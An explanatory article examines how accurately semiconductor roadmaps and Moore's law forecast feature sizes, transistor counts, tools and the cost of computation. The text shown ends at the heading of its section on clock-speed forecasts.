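# The track record of semiconductor roadmaps as forecasts of computing cost

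## What are Moore's law and the chip roadmaps, and how do they bear on the cost of computing?

A semiconductor roadmap is a document in which the chip industry sets dated targets for the size of a chip's features, the number of transistors (the electrical switches that make up digital circuits) on it, its speed and the cost of each transistor. US companies, universities and government agencies drew up the first comprehensive one in 1992, and international groups have published successors since. Each covers about the next fifteen years. The roadmaps grew out of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have used both to project the cost of computing.

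Moore's law and the roadmaps describe chips, but the cost of a calculation also depends on several other things.

### Moore's two statements

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which carry many components on one piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore 1965) bases its forecast on the cost per component. Adding components to a simple circuit lowers that cost, because the same silicon and package hold more of them. Past a certain point, larger circuits are defective so often that the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, the cost per component is lowest at some particular number of components per circuit. Moore estimated that number at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975.

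The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he extended the line. It was a short line. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, it ran through five points from the years 1959 to 1964. (The forecast nevertheless came close: the Los Angeles Times, in *Better, Cheaper Chips*, counted nine doublings in the following decade instead of ten.)

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its causes. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines and spacings, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuits and devices, meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but he allowed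 for only one more factor of four from cleverness, because the newest memory design already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This method was better than extending a trend line because it gave him a reason to expect a slowdown that the line did not show.

The name "Moore's law" came from Carver Mead, who popularised it in the 1970s, and people have since used it for more than one rate. The 2001 roadmap defines it as a doubling of components per chip every 18 months and doesn't mention minimum cost. Anyone who projects Moore's law has to say which version they mean, because over ten years a one-year doubling time gives a factor of 1,024 and a two-year doubling time gives 32.

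### Dennard scaling

*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out that if a manufacturer simply kept adding transistors to a chip, the heat they give off would melt it. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM found a way to avoid this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They worked out how to shrink a MOSFET, the standard type of transistor, in which a voltage on a "gate" turns a current on and off in the silicon beneath.

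If a designer multiplies every dimension by 0.7, the usual step from one manufacturing generation (a process node) to the next, the rule has the following consequences.

- **Size.** Length and width both fall to 0.7, so each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area. Twice as many fit on the same chip.
- **Voltage.** The designer cuts the voltage to 0.7 as well, and raises the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by the inverse factor, 1.4. The electric field inside the transistor then stays as it was, and the device behaves like a small copy of the old one. The current also falls to 0.7.
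- **Delay.** To switch, a circuit has to charge or drain a small store of electricity, its capacitance. The store has half the area but a thinner insulating layer, and the net effect is a capacitance of 0.7. Delay equals voltage times capacitance divided by current: 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7. The circuit can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- **Power.** Power per circuit is voltage times current, 0.7 × 0.7, or about half. Since each circuit also occupies half the area, the heat from each square millimetre does not change.

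The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) reaches the same result by multiplying the factors that determine power density, which are gates per unit area, capacitance per gate, clock frequency and the square of the voltage. With a shrink factor of κ = 1.4, power density changes by κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1, so it stays constant. The energy for a single switching event falls by a factor of κ³, to a little over a third of its previous value.

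One generation of shrinking gave a chip twice as many gates, each 1.4 times as fast, at roughly the same size, price and power. The chip could therefore do about 2.8 times the work for the same money, though only the factor of two from the extra gates comes from Moore's law.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at two scales a factor of five apart, with insulating layers 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they also shrank the voltage and current axes fivefold, the two sets of measured curves nearly coincided. They also reported that some properties do not improve with shrinking. A transistor still leaks a little current below its switching voltage, and how steeply that leakage falls off depends on temperature, not size. Thinner wires have more resistance, and signals on long wires get no faster. Manufacturers did not always follow the rule, and the National Research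 Council notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Leakage helped end Dennard scaling in the mid-2000s.

### The roadmaps

Each new generation of chips needed new machines, materials and design tools, some of which took suppliers many years to develop. There was also a national motive. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* recounts that Japan had overtaken the United States in semiconductor market share in the mid-1980s, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US trade body, wanted research money to be better directed.

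Spencer and Seidel describe the origins of the first roadmaps in *International Technology Roadmaps*. SEMATECH, a US consortium of chip makers, held planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 a federal advisory committee co-sponsored another, on whether the country could reach 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, about a generation ahead of existing forecasts. The industry generally thought it could, though people questioned whether the faster schedule would pay. The SIA then took over the work, with Moore as chair of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, where eleven working groups debated drafts they had circulated beforehand.

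A 1994 revision was called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Its organisers' central assumption was that complexity would keep rising fourfold every three years for another fifteen years. Many experts challenged this, but Spencer and Seidel report that the assumption stayed because nobody could get agreement on when or how a slowdown would come. A steady trend across fifteen years of a roadmap table may therefore reflect only the lack of an agreed alternative.

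The last NTRS appeared in 1997. The next year the SIA invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with a full edition every second year until 2015. Its successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering society IEEE since 2017.

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) was the work of 839 volunteer experts, a little over half of them from chip makers. A central committee drew up a summary table of headline targets, and working groups for lithography (the printing of circuit patterns), wiring, design, testing and other fields worked out what each field would have to deliver. The committee based its targets partly on the "compelling economic strategy" of keeping up the historical rate of advance, and also meant them to offset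 the working groups' tendency to be conservative. This is a sensible way to set goals, but it biases the targets towards optimism when they are used as forecasts.

The main measure of feature size in the tables is half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated features on a chip. The 2001 edition projects that the half-pitch of memory chips will fall from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 65 in 2007 and 22 in 2016. It has a column for every year up to 2007 and for every third year after that. Each date is a "year of production", the year when two companies reach 10,000 parts a month. The targets therefore describe the most advanced factories, and many others run older generations of technology at any given date.

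Colours in the roadmap tables show how ready the technology is. White cells mark requirements for which manufacturable solutions exist and are being refined, yellow cells mark those with a known solution, and red cells mark those with no known solution. A column of red across a table became known as the "Red Brick Wall". In 2001 most of the red began within five years. The ITRS warned that it would be a serious mistake to assume that every number, whatever its colour, was certain to be implemented, and it allowed that the industry might reach some red values late and others never. Kyu follows one case in which the industry did meet a red requirement. The 2001 table marked the size of a memory cell red twelve years out, and the industry had met that requirement by 2013.

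The roadmaps covered cost from the start. Their basic premise was that the cost per function (a transistor or a bit of memory) would fall by about 25% a year. The 2001 edition sets a steeper requirement of 29% a year, because buyers expect twice as many functions every two years at the same price. In the 1992 targets, the savings come mostly from fitting more logic gates on each square centimetre of silicon. The number of gates rises about thirteenfold between 1992 and 2007, while the cost of processing that area falls only from $4.00 to $3.50. The roadmaps leave out demand. The 2013 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* carries a notice that it is for technology assessment only, without regard to commercial considerations about individual products, and IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2021) repeats it. Kyu also finds no analysis of market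 behaviour in the roadmaps. A chip's selling price, which is what a buyer of computation pays, depends on the market as well as on manufacturing cost.

### From the chip to the cost of an operation

An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers hold quantities with a fractional part. The number a chip performs each second is its FLOP/s. The hardware part of the cost of one operation is

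*(cost per transistor × transistors per arithmetic unit) ÷ (operations per unit per second × share of peak realised × seconds in service)*

and electricity comes on top. The transistors per unit include the unit's share of memory, wiring and control circuits, and a unit that handles shorter numbers needs fewer of them. Operations per second are the clock frequency times the operations completed in each clock cycle; the 2001 ITRS describes processor speed in the same form, as clock frequency times instructions per cycle. The share of peak enters because the figure on a data sheet assumes that every unit is always busy. In real programs units often wait for data.

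A hypothetical chip has 50 billion transistors and a price of $10,000, or 20 cents per million transistors. If each arithmetic unit needs 5 million transistors, the chip holds 10,000 units. If each unit performs two operations per cycle at one billion cycles a second, the chip's peak is 20 trillion FLOP/s. A program that achieves 40% of this peak runs at 8 trillion FLOP/s. Over four years of continuous use, about 126 million seconds, the chip performs roughly 10²¹ operations, so its price works out to about $9.90 per 10¹⁸ operations. If it draws 500 watts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of power cost about $1,750, which adds $1.70 per 10¹⁸ operations and brings the total to about $11.60.

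If the cost per transistor halves and everything else stays fixed, the total falls by 43%, to about $6.70, rather than by half, because the electricity bill does not change. If instead the program realises 20% of peak, the total doubles to about $23. Scrapping the original chip after two years has almost the same effect. A forecaster could therefore predict the cost of a transistor perfectly and still miss the cost of an operation by a factor of two. The headline tables of the 2001 roadmap cover cost, clock and power, but not the share of peak or the years in service.

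Many forecasts use price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, rather than the full cost of computing. Its inverse is the hardware part of that cost, before adjusting for how much of its peak speed the hardware achieves in use and how long it stays in service.

The cost of a result, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), is the number of operations required times the cost of each. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations with no change in the chip. If the operations required halved every year while the cost of each fell by 29%, the cost of the result would fall by about 65% a year. Attributing that entire 65% to hardware would greatly overstate the progress in chips.

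### Growth rates, doubling times and two kinds of error

Writers on computing give rates of progress in several forms, which are easy to confuse. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. A 29% fall in the cost of a transistor is equivalent to a 41% rise in the number of transistors a dollar buys, because 1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41.

| Growth per year in what a dollar buys | Equivalent yearly fall in cost | Doubling time (years) | Factor over ten years |
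|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 18% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 30% | 23% | 2.6 | 14 |
| 41% | 29% | 2.0 | 31 |
| 49% | 33% | 1.7 | 54 |
| 59% | 37% | 1.5 | 100 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0 | 1,024 |

The 1994 organisers assumed a fourfold rise every three years, which corresponds to the 59% row, though their figure was for components per chip, not per dollar. The annual growth rate depends as much on the length of a generation as on the gain within it. The 2013 ITRS reports that new technologies arrived every three years in the 1980s and every two in the 1990s. Ideal Dennard scaling gives 2.8 times the work per generation, which is growth of 41% a year with three-year generations and 68% with two-year generations.

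There are two ways to score a forecast against what happened. The date error is the number of years by which the industry reached a forecast level early or late. If a table forecasts a level for 2010 and the industry reaches it in 2013, the date error is three years (late). The rate error is the forecast annual growth rate minus the actual one. If the forecast rate was 41% and the actual rate was 30%, the rate error is 11 percentage points.

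A forecast can get the rate of progress right and still get the dates wrong. If progress is delayed once and then resumes at the old pace, the date error stays the same size, but an error in the rate makes the date error grow. For example, if a forecast assumes 41% annual growth and the actual figure is 30%, the level due in ten years takes about thirteen, and the level due in fifteen takes nearly twenty. The effect of a given delay also depends on how fast the quantity was changing. Being three years late means being off by a factor of 2.8 if the doubling time is two years, and by a factor of eight if it is one year.

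Even modest differences in how fast costs fall each year become large over a roadmap's full span. The National Academies reported a projection, based mainly on the 1999 roadmap, that the cost per transistor would fall by roughly 18% a year. The 2001 roadmap set a requirement that the cost per function fall by 29% a year. Over fifteen years, costs would fall by a factor of about 20 at the first rate and about 170 at the second.

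## Did smaller features, denser chips and new tools arrive when the roadmaps said?

Feature sizes mostly reached the roadmaps' targets within three years of the forecast date, and more often early than late. Forecasts for memory capacity, chip area and new manufacturing tools were much less accurate. Some targets were met seven to eleven years late, and others were never met.

Calculating a roadmap's date error requires knowing when the forecast feature size arrived. The most consistent series comes from the roadmap organisation itself. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) gives a half-pitch for every year from 1999 on. For DRAM, the main working memory of computers, the half-pitch falls from 180 nanometres in 2000 to 90 in 2005 and 45 in 2010. The series is a smooth curve, so a date read off it could easily be wrong by a year.

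Allan's later series also shows slower progress than the roadmap's leaders reported at the time. In *A high-level view*, Gargini and Doering (2002), the roadmap's chairman and US vice chairman, wrote that the industry had reached 130 nanometres in 2001, a year ahead of target. Allan's series gives a half-pitch of 157 nanometres in 2001 and 130 in 2002. The table uses Allan's series for every year that series covers. Sizes are DRAM half-pitches unless a row is labelled otherwise.

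| Source of forecast | Forecast | Horizon (years) | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 65,000 components per chip in 1975 | 10 | 32,000 to 65,000 in 1975 | 0–1 year late |
| Federal workshop, 1991 | 0.12 µm in 2000 | 9 | 2003 | 3 years late |
| US roadmap, 1992 | 0.18 µm in 2001 | 9 | 1999 or 2000 | 1–2 years early |
| US roadmap, 1992 | 0.10 µm in 2007 | 15 | 2004 | 3 years early |
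| US roadmap, 1992 | 4-gigabit memory chip in 2004 | 12 | 2011 | 7 years late |
| US roadmap, 1992 | 16-gigabit memory chip in 2007 | 15 | About 2018 | 11 years late |
| US roadmap, 1992 | Logic chips of 1,250 mm² in 2007 | 15 | Ordinary chips still below 860 mm² | Not reached |
| NTRS, 1994 | 0.07 µm in 2010 | 16 | 2007 | 3 years early |
| ITRS, 1999 | 100 nm in 2005 | 6 | 2004 | 1 year early |
| ITRS, 1999 | 35 nm in 2014 | 15 | 2011 | 3 years early |
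| ITRS, 1999 | Wiring insulator with a constant below 1.5 in 2008 | 9 | About 2.5 a decade later | Not reached |
| ITRS, 2001 | 90 nm in 2004 | 3 | 2005 | 1 year late |
| ITRS, 2001 | 45 nm in 2010 | 9 | 2010 | None |
| ITRS, 2001 | 22 nm in 2016 | 15 | About 2015 | 1 year early |
| ITRS, 2001 | Transistor gates 25 nm long in 2007 | 6 | Late 2010 | 3–4 years late |
| ITRS, 2009 | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography as an option for 2013 | 4 | 2018–19 | 5–6 years late |
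| ITRS, 2009 | 450 mm wafers in production in 2014–16 | 5–7 | Not by 2026 | At least 10 years late |
| ITRS, 2015 | Gate-all-around transistors in 2019 | 4 | 2022 | 3 years late |
| ITRS, 2015 | Shrinking stops paying in 2021 | 6 | Slower shrinking, no stop | Partly right |

### Moore's 65,000 components

Moore's forecast for 1975 came true for one unusual chip, a charge-coupled memory, which stores bits as packets of charge and passes them along rows of electrodes. It was the most complex device in his 1975 review. If the count starts from a single component in 1959, the 65,000-fold rise he reported matches his forecast exactly. The Los Angeles Times counted nine doublings, which implies about 32,000 components, a year behind the forecast.

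Ordinary products were further behind Moore's forecast. The Intel 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors in 1971, when doubling every year would have given about 4,000. Intel's 8080 had roughly 5,000 in 1974, when the forecast was 32,000. Conventional memory did better than processors because it repeats one small cell in a regular grid. By 1976 customers were receiving 16-kilobit DRAMs, which have about 33,000 components because each bit needs a transistor and a capacitor. Whether the forecast succeeded therefore depends on whether one uses the largest chip of the year or a typical one, and the same choice affects every later count of transistors.

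### The US roadmaps of the 1990s

The 1992 roadmap, whose summary table Spencer and Seidel reproduce, projected that features would shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, in three-year steps. The first step, to 0.35 micrometres, came on time in 1995. The next two took two years each instead of three, with the industry reaching 0.25 micrometres in 1997 and 0.18 in 1999, according to the 2001 ITRS. By 2007, the feature size in Allan's series was 68 nanometres, compared with the roadmap's 100 nanometres (0.10 micrometres).

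The 1992 table implies that the number of features in a given area would grow by 24% a year. It actually grew by about 30% a year to 2007, so the forecast was about six percentage points too low. After fifteen years, actual density was roughly twice what the table implied.

The forecast for memory capacity erred in the opposite direction, even though smaller features should have helped chips reach it. The table shows DRAM capacity rising from 16 megabits per chip in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007, a factor of 1,024. Dividing that growth into its causes, as Moore did in 1975, shows what the forecast relied on. Making features five times finer gives a factor of 25, and enlarging the chip from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres gives another 7.6. The remaining factor of 5.4 had to come from more compact memory cells and better use of the chip's surface.

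Allan puts the capacity of a DRAM chip at 2 gigabits in 2009, when the half-pitch was 52 nanometres. That is 128 times the 1992 capacity. Finer features alone account for a factor of 92, and larger chips and better cells together account for the remaining factor of 1.4. The 1992 roadmap had expected larger chips and better cells to contribute a factor of 41 by 2007. Four-gigabit chips, due in 2004, arrived in 2011, and 16-gigabit chips entered volume production around 2018.

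The reason is largely commercial. Memory is a commodity, and the 2001 ITRS explains that pressure to cut costs led manufacturers to make DRAM chips as small as they could. That edition gives a production DRAM only 183 square millimetres in 2007, less than a fifth of the 1992 figure, and Allan's slides for the 2009 edition show a target below 60. Manufacturers didn't have to build the giant chips because buyers who want more memory can put several small ones on a circuit board.

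Processors also ran into a physical limit. The machine that prints a chip exposes one rectangular field at a time. The largest standard field is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, so a chip of 1,250 square millimetres doesn't fit. The 2001 ITRS instead forecast that high-performance processors would stay at 310 square millimetres through 2016. It also forecast that rising costs would force the field down to 572 square millimetres. That forecast was wrong too, and the makers of AI chips now use almost all of the 858-square-millimetre field.

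### Three editions between 1999 and 2001

The 1999 ITRS returned to three-year steps, with 130 nanometres in 2002, 100 in 2005 and 35 in 2014. It also warned of a "100 nm Wall" in 2005, beyond which many of the requirements had no known manufacturable solutions. The 2001 edition said the industry might hit the wall as early as 2003. The half-pitch passed 100 nanometres in 2004 and kept shrinking. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition* (2011) lists 36 nanometres for 2011, so the 35 nanometres due in 2014 came about three years early.

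The committee's 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, describes three scenarios it discussed before settling on new dates. All three start from 130 nanometres in 2001 and assume a new generation every three years in the long run, but they put the next step at 100 nanometres in 2005, 100 in 2004, or 90 in 2004. The committee used only the fastest scenario, which it called the "best case opportunity", to fill in the published tables.

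Allan's series gives 103 nanometres in 2004, 68 in 2007 and 45 in 2010. The middle scenario, with 100, 70 and 50 in those years, was the closest in 2004 and 2007. The fastest scenario, with 90, 65 and 45, matched it in 2010. The tables showed a single path and left out the committee's uncertainty, of about a year, over when the next generation would arrive.

The 2001 edition adopted the fast path, so it forecast 90 nanometres for 2004, 45 for 2010 and 22 for 2016. Its success in 2010 was partly luck. If Allan's figures are right, the edition started from a half-pitch of 130 nanometres when the industry had only reached 157. It then forecast three years per generation, when the average between 2000 and 2010 was two and a half. The optimistic starting point and the pessimistic rate had cancelled out by 2010. The evidence for 2016 is less exact because it relies on manufacturers' labels. Samsung,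 Micron and SK Hynix moved to memory processes that they called 20 or 21 nanometres in 2014 and 2015, and Allan notes that memory labels stay close to the real half-pitch.

The worst revision was to the length of the transistor's gate, the smallest feature on a processor and one that affects its speed. Gate lengths had been shrinking faster than half-pitch, partly because manufacturers had learned to etch a gate narrower than the line they printed. Gargini and Doering report that the 1999 edition had implied a 25-nanometre gate in about 2013, and that the 2001 edition brought it forward almost six years, to 2007. In Allan's figures, the gate measures 32 nanometres in 2007, stays at 29 through 2008 and 2009, and falls below 25 late in 2010. The 1999 edition's date was therefore more than two years too late, and the 2001 edition's was three to four years too early.

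The long-range target was even less accurate. The 2001 edition projected 9-nanometre gates in 2016, but ten years later the ITRS listed 15.3 nanometres for 2016 and 12.8 for 2018. The committee had treated a few years of unusually fast progress as the start of a new trend. Very short gates leak current when the transistor is off, and manufacturers found other ways to improve performance, such as straining the silicon crystal so that charge moves through it more easily.

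### How node names came loose from dimensions

Process nodes used to be named after the half-pitch of DRAM, and each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits as the last and arrived about three years later. By 2001 this was breaking down. Processor gates and memory half-pitches were shrinking at different speeds, and some companies sold "half nodes", such as 150 nanometres between 180 and 130. Rounding also caused some confusion. Multiplying 130 nanometres by 0.7 gives about 90, but earlier editions of the roadmap had rounded to 100, and the 2001 ITRS notes that some regions would keep the old series, with every milestone a year earlier.

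The 2011 ITRS avoids the term "technology node" altogether. It explains that press releases had been announcing "node acceleration", often without defining their criteria, and that no single dimension could represent progress in every product.

Processor labels had become especially misleading. Allan lists a real half-pitch of 76 nanometres for the "45nm" node, 54 for "32nm" and 38 for "22nm". The 2001 edition's forecasts of 45 nanometres in 2010 and 32 in 2013 imply 38 in the middle of 2011. Allan's chart places the "22nm" processors in 2011, so the forecast for their actual half-pitch was right to within about half a year. Comparing their label with the 2001 forecast of 22 nanometres in 2016 would make the industry appear five years early.

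The gap between label and dimension has since widened. A "3nm" process has a minimum metal half-pitch of about 12 nanometres. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) covers a plan by the Belgian research centre imec whose last label is shorter than the 0.54-nanometre repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

Half-pitch also became a poorer guide to density. The 2001 ITRS assumed that the area of a four-transistor logic gate would stay at 320 squares, each one half-pitch on a side, in every year to 2016. The model in Allan's slides uses 175 squares. Better layout had nearly doubled the density that a given half-pitch allowed.

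The 2011 ITRS projected that the half-pitch of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, would fall from 22 nanometres in 2011 to 8 in 2022. Manufacturers stopped shrinking it at around 15 nanometres and began stacking cells in layers. The half-pitch forecast was wrong, but storage per chip kept rising. Surf Wiki lists a Micron package of 16 chips, each with 232 layers, that holds 5.3 trillion transistors.

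### The wall of 2021

The last ITRS, the 2015 edition, forecast that shrinking features further would stop being economical in 2021, after which it would be cheaper to build upwards, according to HPCwire. Its contributors maintained that Moore's law would continue, because stacking transistors in layers would keep raising the number per chip. They expected manufacturers to adopt gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate encloses the channel on every side, around 2019.

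Circuits kept shrinking after 2021. TSMC and Samsung introduced "3nm" processes in 2022, and TSMC's "2nm" process followed in 2025. But the gains became smaller and less even. The ITRS's ideal was to cut the area of a circuit by more than half every two to three years. TSMC advertises only about 15% more transistors per unit area for its first 2nm process than for the 3nm version before it. The static memory cell, a standard block in every processor, takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5nm process of 2020 and the most widely used version of its 3nm process, so that component stopped shrinking about when the ITRS had forecast.

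Stacking has been slow to take over outside flash memory. Samsung started making gate-all-around transistors in 2022, three years late, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. Chipmakers still don't stack transistors in processors the way the 2015 edition forecast, though imec's current roadmap includes it. The LessWrong essay *the pace of progress 4 years later* finds that the IRDS has significantly delayed several of its targets. The essay attributes part of the delay to advanced packaging and to designing circuits and manufacturing processes together, for example by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Both reduce the need for tighter pitches, so a delay in pitch doesn't always delay gains in density by as much.

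### Transistor counts through 2025

Transistor counts are easier to check than half-pitches, and they don't depend on node names. The 2001 ITRS projected that a high-performance processor would grow from 276 million transistors in 2001 to 2.2 billion in 2010 and 8.8 billion in 2016. The count doubles every three years because the committee expected features to shrink more slowly and held the chip's area constant.

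The forecast transistor count for 2010 was almost exactly right. Allan cites an Intel Itanium processor, due in the first quarter of that year, as the first microprocessor with two billion transistors. However, it occupied about 700 square millimetres instead of the forecast 310, and Intel made it with an older process. Because chip sizes differ, density is a fairer comparison. The forecast for 2016 works out at 28.5 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's P100, a large graphics chip of that year, had about 25 million, and a large Intel server processor had about 16 million. The forecast was close for graphics chips but much too high for server processors, where fast, less densely packed circuits take up more of the area.

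*MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026) describes a public database of general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs) that MIT launched on 17 November 2026. It is a better source for long-run trends than lists of famous chips. The database merges records that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleague Zachary Schmidt had been compiling for about five years with work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. It also builds on an older Stanford collection.

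In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots transistors per CPU from 1975 to 2025. He takes the geometric mean for each year, fits a trend to the whole period and compares it with a line that doubles every two years. He concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". A slightly longer doubling time makes a large difference over fifty years. If counts doubled every 2.2 years instead of every two, they would end at about a fifth of the level on that line.

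Transistor counts on the largest chips kept doubling on schedule for longer. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* starts from the 4004's 2,300 transistors in 1971 and doubles the count every two years, which gives 54 billion in 2020. Nvidia's A100, released that year, had 54 billion. This match is weak evidence about typical processors, because the A100 was one of the largest chips that chipmaking machines could print in 2020. It covers 826 square millimetres, compared with about 12 for the 4004.

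Extending the same calculation shows how the leaders have fallen behind since.

| Chip | Transistors | Two-year doubling from the 4004 | Share of the line | Share per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 54 billion | 54 billion | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia B100 (2024) | 208 billion | 218 billion | 95% | 48% |
| Apple M3 Ultra (2025) | 184 billion | 309 billion | 60% | 30% |

The B100 and the M3 Ultra each combine two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, in one package. The B100 is almost on the line when counted as a package, but about two years behind when counted per die. The M3 Ultra is three and a half years behind per die. Joining two dies doubles the number of transistors without making any of them cheaper. The count per die is closer to what Moore meant in 1965, because his argument concerned the number of components on one piece of silicon at the lowest cost.

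### Tools and materials

Feature sizes shrank on schedule even though many of the technologies expected to make this possible did not arrive on schedule. Lithography is the clearest example. Printing finer patterns generally requires light of a shorter wavelength, and the industry repeatedly expected to need a new kind of light sooner than it did. Spencer and Seidel recall that SEMATECH's workshops of 1987 and 1988 considered X-rays for features of 0.35 micrometres. Manufacturers instead extended their existing ultraviolet tools to that size, though the industry did not decide to do this until 1994. In 2001 the ITRS was comparing light of 248, 193 and 157 nanometres. The industry dropped the 157-nanometre option and put water between the lens and the wafer, which let the 193-nanometre tools print finer lines.

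Allan's slides list extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, as an alternative to double patterning for 32-nanometre features in 2013. Double patterning splits one dense pattern into two sparser ones and prints them in turn. Samsung and TSMC first used EUV in volume in 2018 and 2019. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors, and for years their light sources were too weak for mass production. In the meantime, chipmakers kept shrinking features with double patterning, and then with more than two exposures per layer. The delay therefore barely affected the dates for feature size, but the extra exposures cost money, which matters for the price of a transistor. The 2009 list for smaller features also included imprinting patterns with a stamp, writing them without a mask and letting molecules arrange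 themselves, and none of the three has become a mainstream way to make processors.

Low-k insulators fell short of the 1999 roadmap's targets. Neighbouring wires on a chip act as a capacitor, and the charge they store slows signals and wastes power. An insulator with a lower dielectric constant, k, reduces this charge. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4, and a vacuum has exactly 1. Gargini and Doering give the 1999 targets as 2.7–3.5 in 2002, 1.6–2.2 in 2005 and below 1.5 in 2008. Reaching such low values means filling the material with holes, and porous insulators crack and absorb chemicals during manufacturing. The 2001 edition relaxed the targets from 2005 on, partly because designers could arrange the wiring layers better. Production materials still had a k of around 2.5 in the late 2010s. No substitute gave the full benefit, so wires remained slower than the 1999 edition required.

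Transistors also needed new materials. The insulating layer under the gate had become so thin that current leaked through it. The 2001 ITRS said a "high-k" replacement, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect, might be necessary by about 2005. According to Allan, the first company began using it in 2007 and the second in 2009. The 2001 edition also suggested that transistors with gates on more than one side might enter manufacturing by about 2007. Intel began producing them in 2011.

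The roadmaps' worst forecasts were of the size of wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers print many chips at once. The 1992 roadmap listed 400-millimetre wafers as an option from 1998, but the industry chose 300-millimetre wafers and began using them in volume around 2001. The next size was to be 450 millimetres, with 2.25 times the area. The 2001 ITRS projected no need for these wafers before 2013, and the 2009 edition, according to Allan, planned pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016. ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, paused its work on the format in 2013. Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in a factory for a handful of customers. As of 2026, no company makes chips on 450-millimetre wafers, so any saving per chip that a roadmap assumed from them has not occurred.

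### Did the roadmaps fulfil themselves?

If every company and supplier plans by the same roadmap, its dates may come true because people act on them. A good record would then be evidence of coordination, but only weak evidence that anyone could foresee the technology. The 2011 ITRS accepts that this view is valid "to a certain extent", since companies used the roadmap to compare themselves with one another and it encouraged research.

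A roadmap could influence arrival dates in two ways. Suppliers who need a common date to aim at would make outcomes cluster around the target, while companies that want to beat their competitors would arrive early. The 2001 ITRS describes the second pattern, in which firms often treated the headline numbers as targets to achieve ahead of schedule, quickly making parts of the roadmap obsolete.

The early arrivals of the 1990s fit the racing account, but they also show that the roadmap's tables did not set the pace. The 1992 and 1994 editions called for three years between generations, and the industry took two. Between 1999 and 2001, after the industry had already sped up, the committees moved the dates for later generations two years earlier. The roadmap and the factories therefore influenced each other.

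Two forecasts from the early 1990s provide something close to a natural test of whether publishing a date changes when a feature size arrives. The federal workshop of 1991 aimed for 0.12 micrometres in 2000, and a year later the industry's roadmap put the same size in 2004. Allan's series dates it to 2003, three years after the workshop's target and one year before the roadmap's. This is a single case, and many of the same organisations took part in both exercises, but it suggests that publishing a date shifts the outcome by less than the three years needed to meet the workshop's target.

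Coordination should matter most for changes that no company can make alone. A chip maker can shrink its transistors with help from a few suppliers, but larger wafers require almost the entire equipment industry to change at once. If roadmaps were self-fulfilling, the 450-millimetre wafer should have been one of their successes. Its failure, along with the long delays to EUV and large memory chips, indicates that agreeing on a date cannot make up for a missing technical solution or for customers who don't want to pay.

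The near-term forecasts of feature size were probably accurate partly because companies worked to meet them. It is impossible to say how much this mattered, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with. But a target that companies will spend money to meet is still a useful prediction for a forecaster. Similarly, the 2011 ITRS presents its targets as reasonable guides to the future where manufacturing solutions or acceptable workarounds are known, and the red cells only as warnings.

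The mechanism may be weaker now. In the 1990s many companies competed to make the most advanced chips and debated the targets in a shared roadmap. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, each with its own plans, and the US trade association that had sponsored the ITRS ended its support after the 2015 edition. The close match between forecast and actual feature sizes from 1992 to 2016 therefore comes from an industry organised quite differently from the one later roadmaps describe.

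## Why did the clock-speed forecasts fail?

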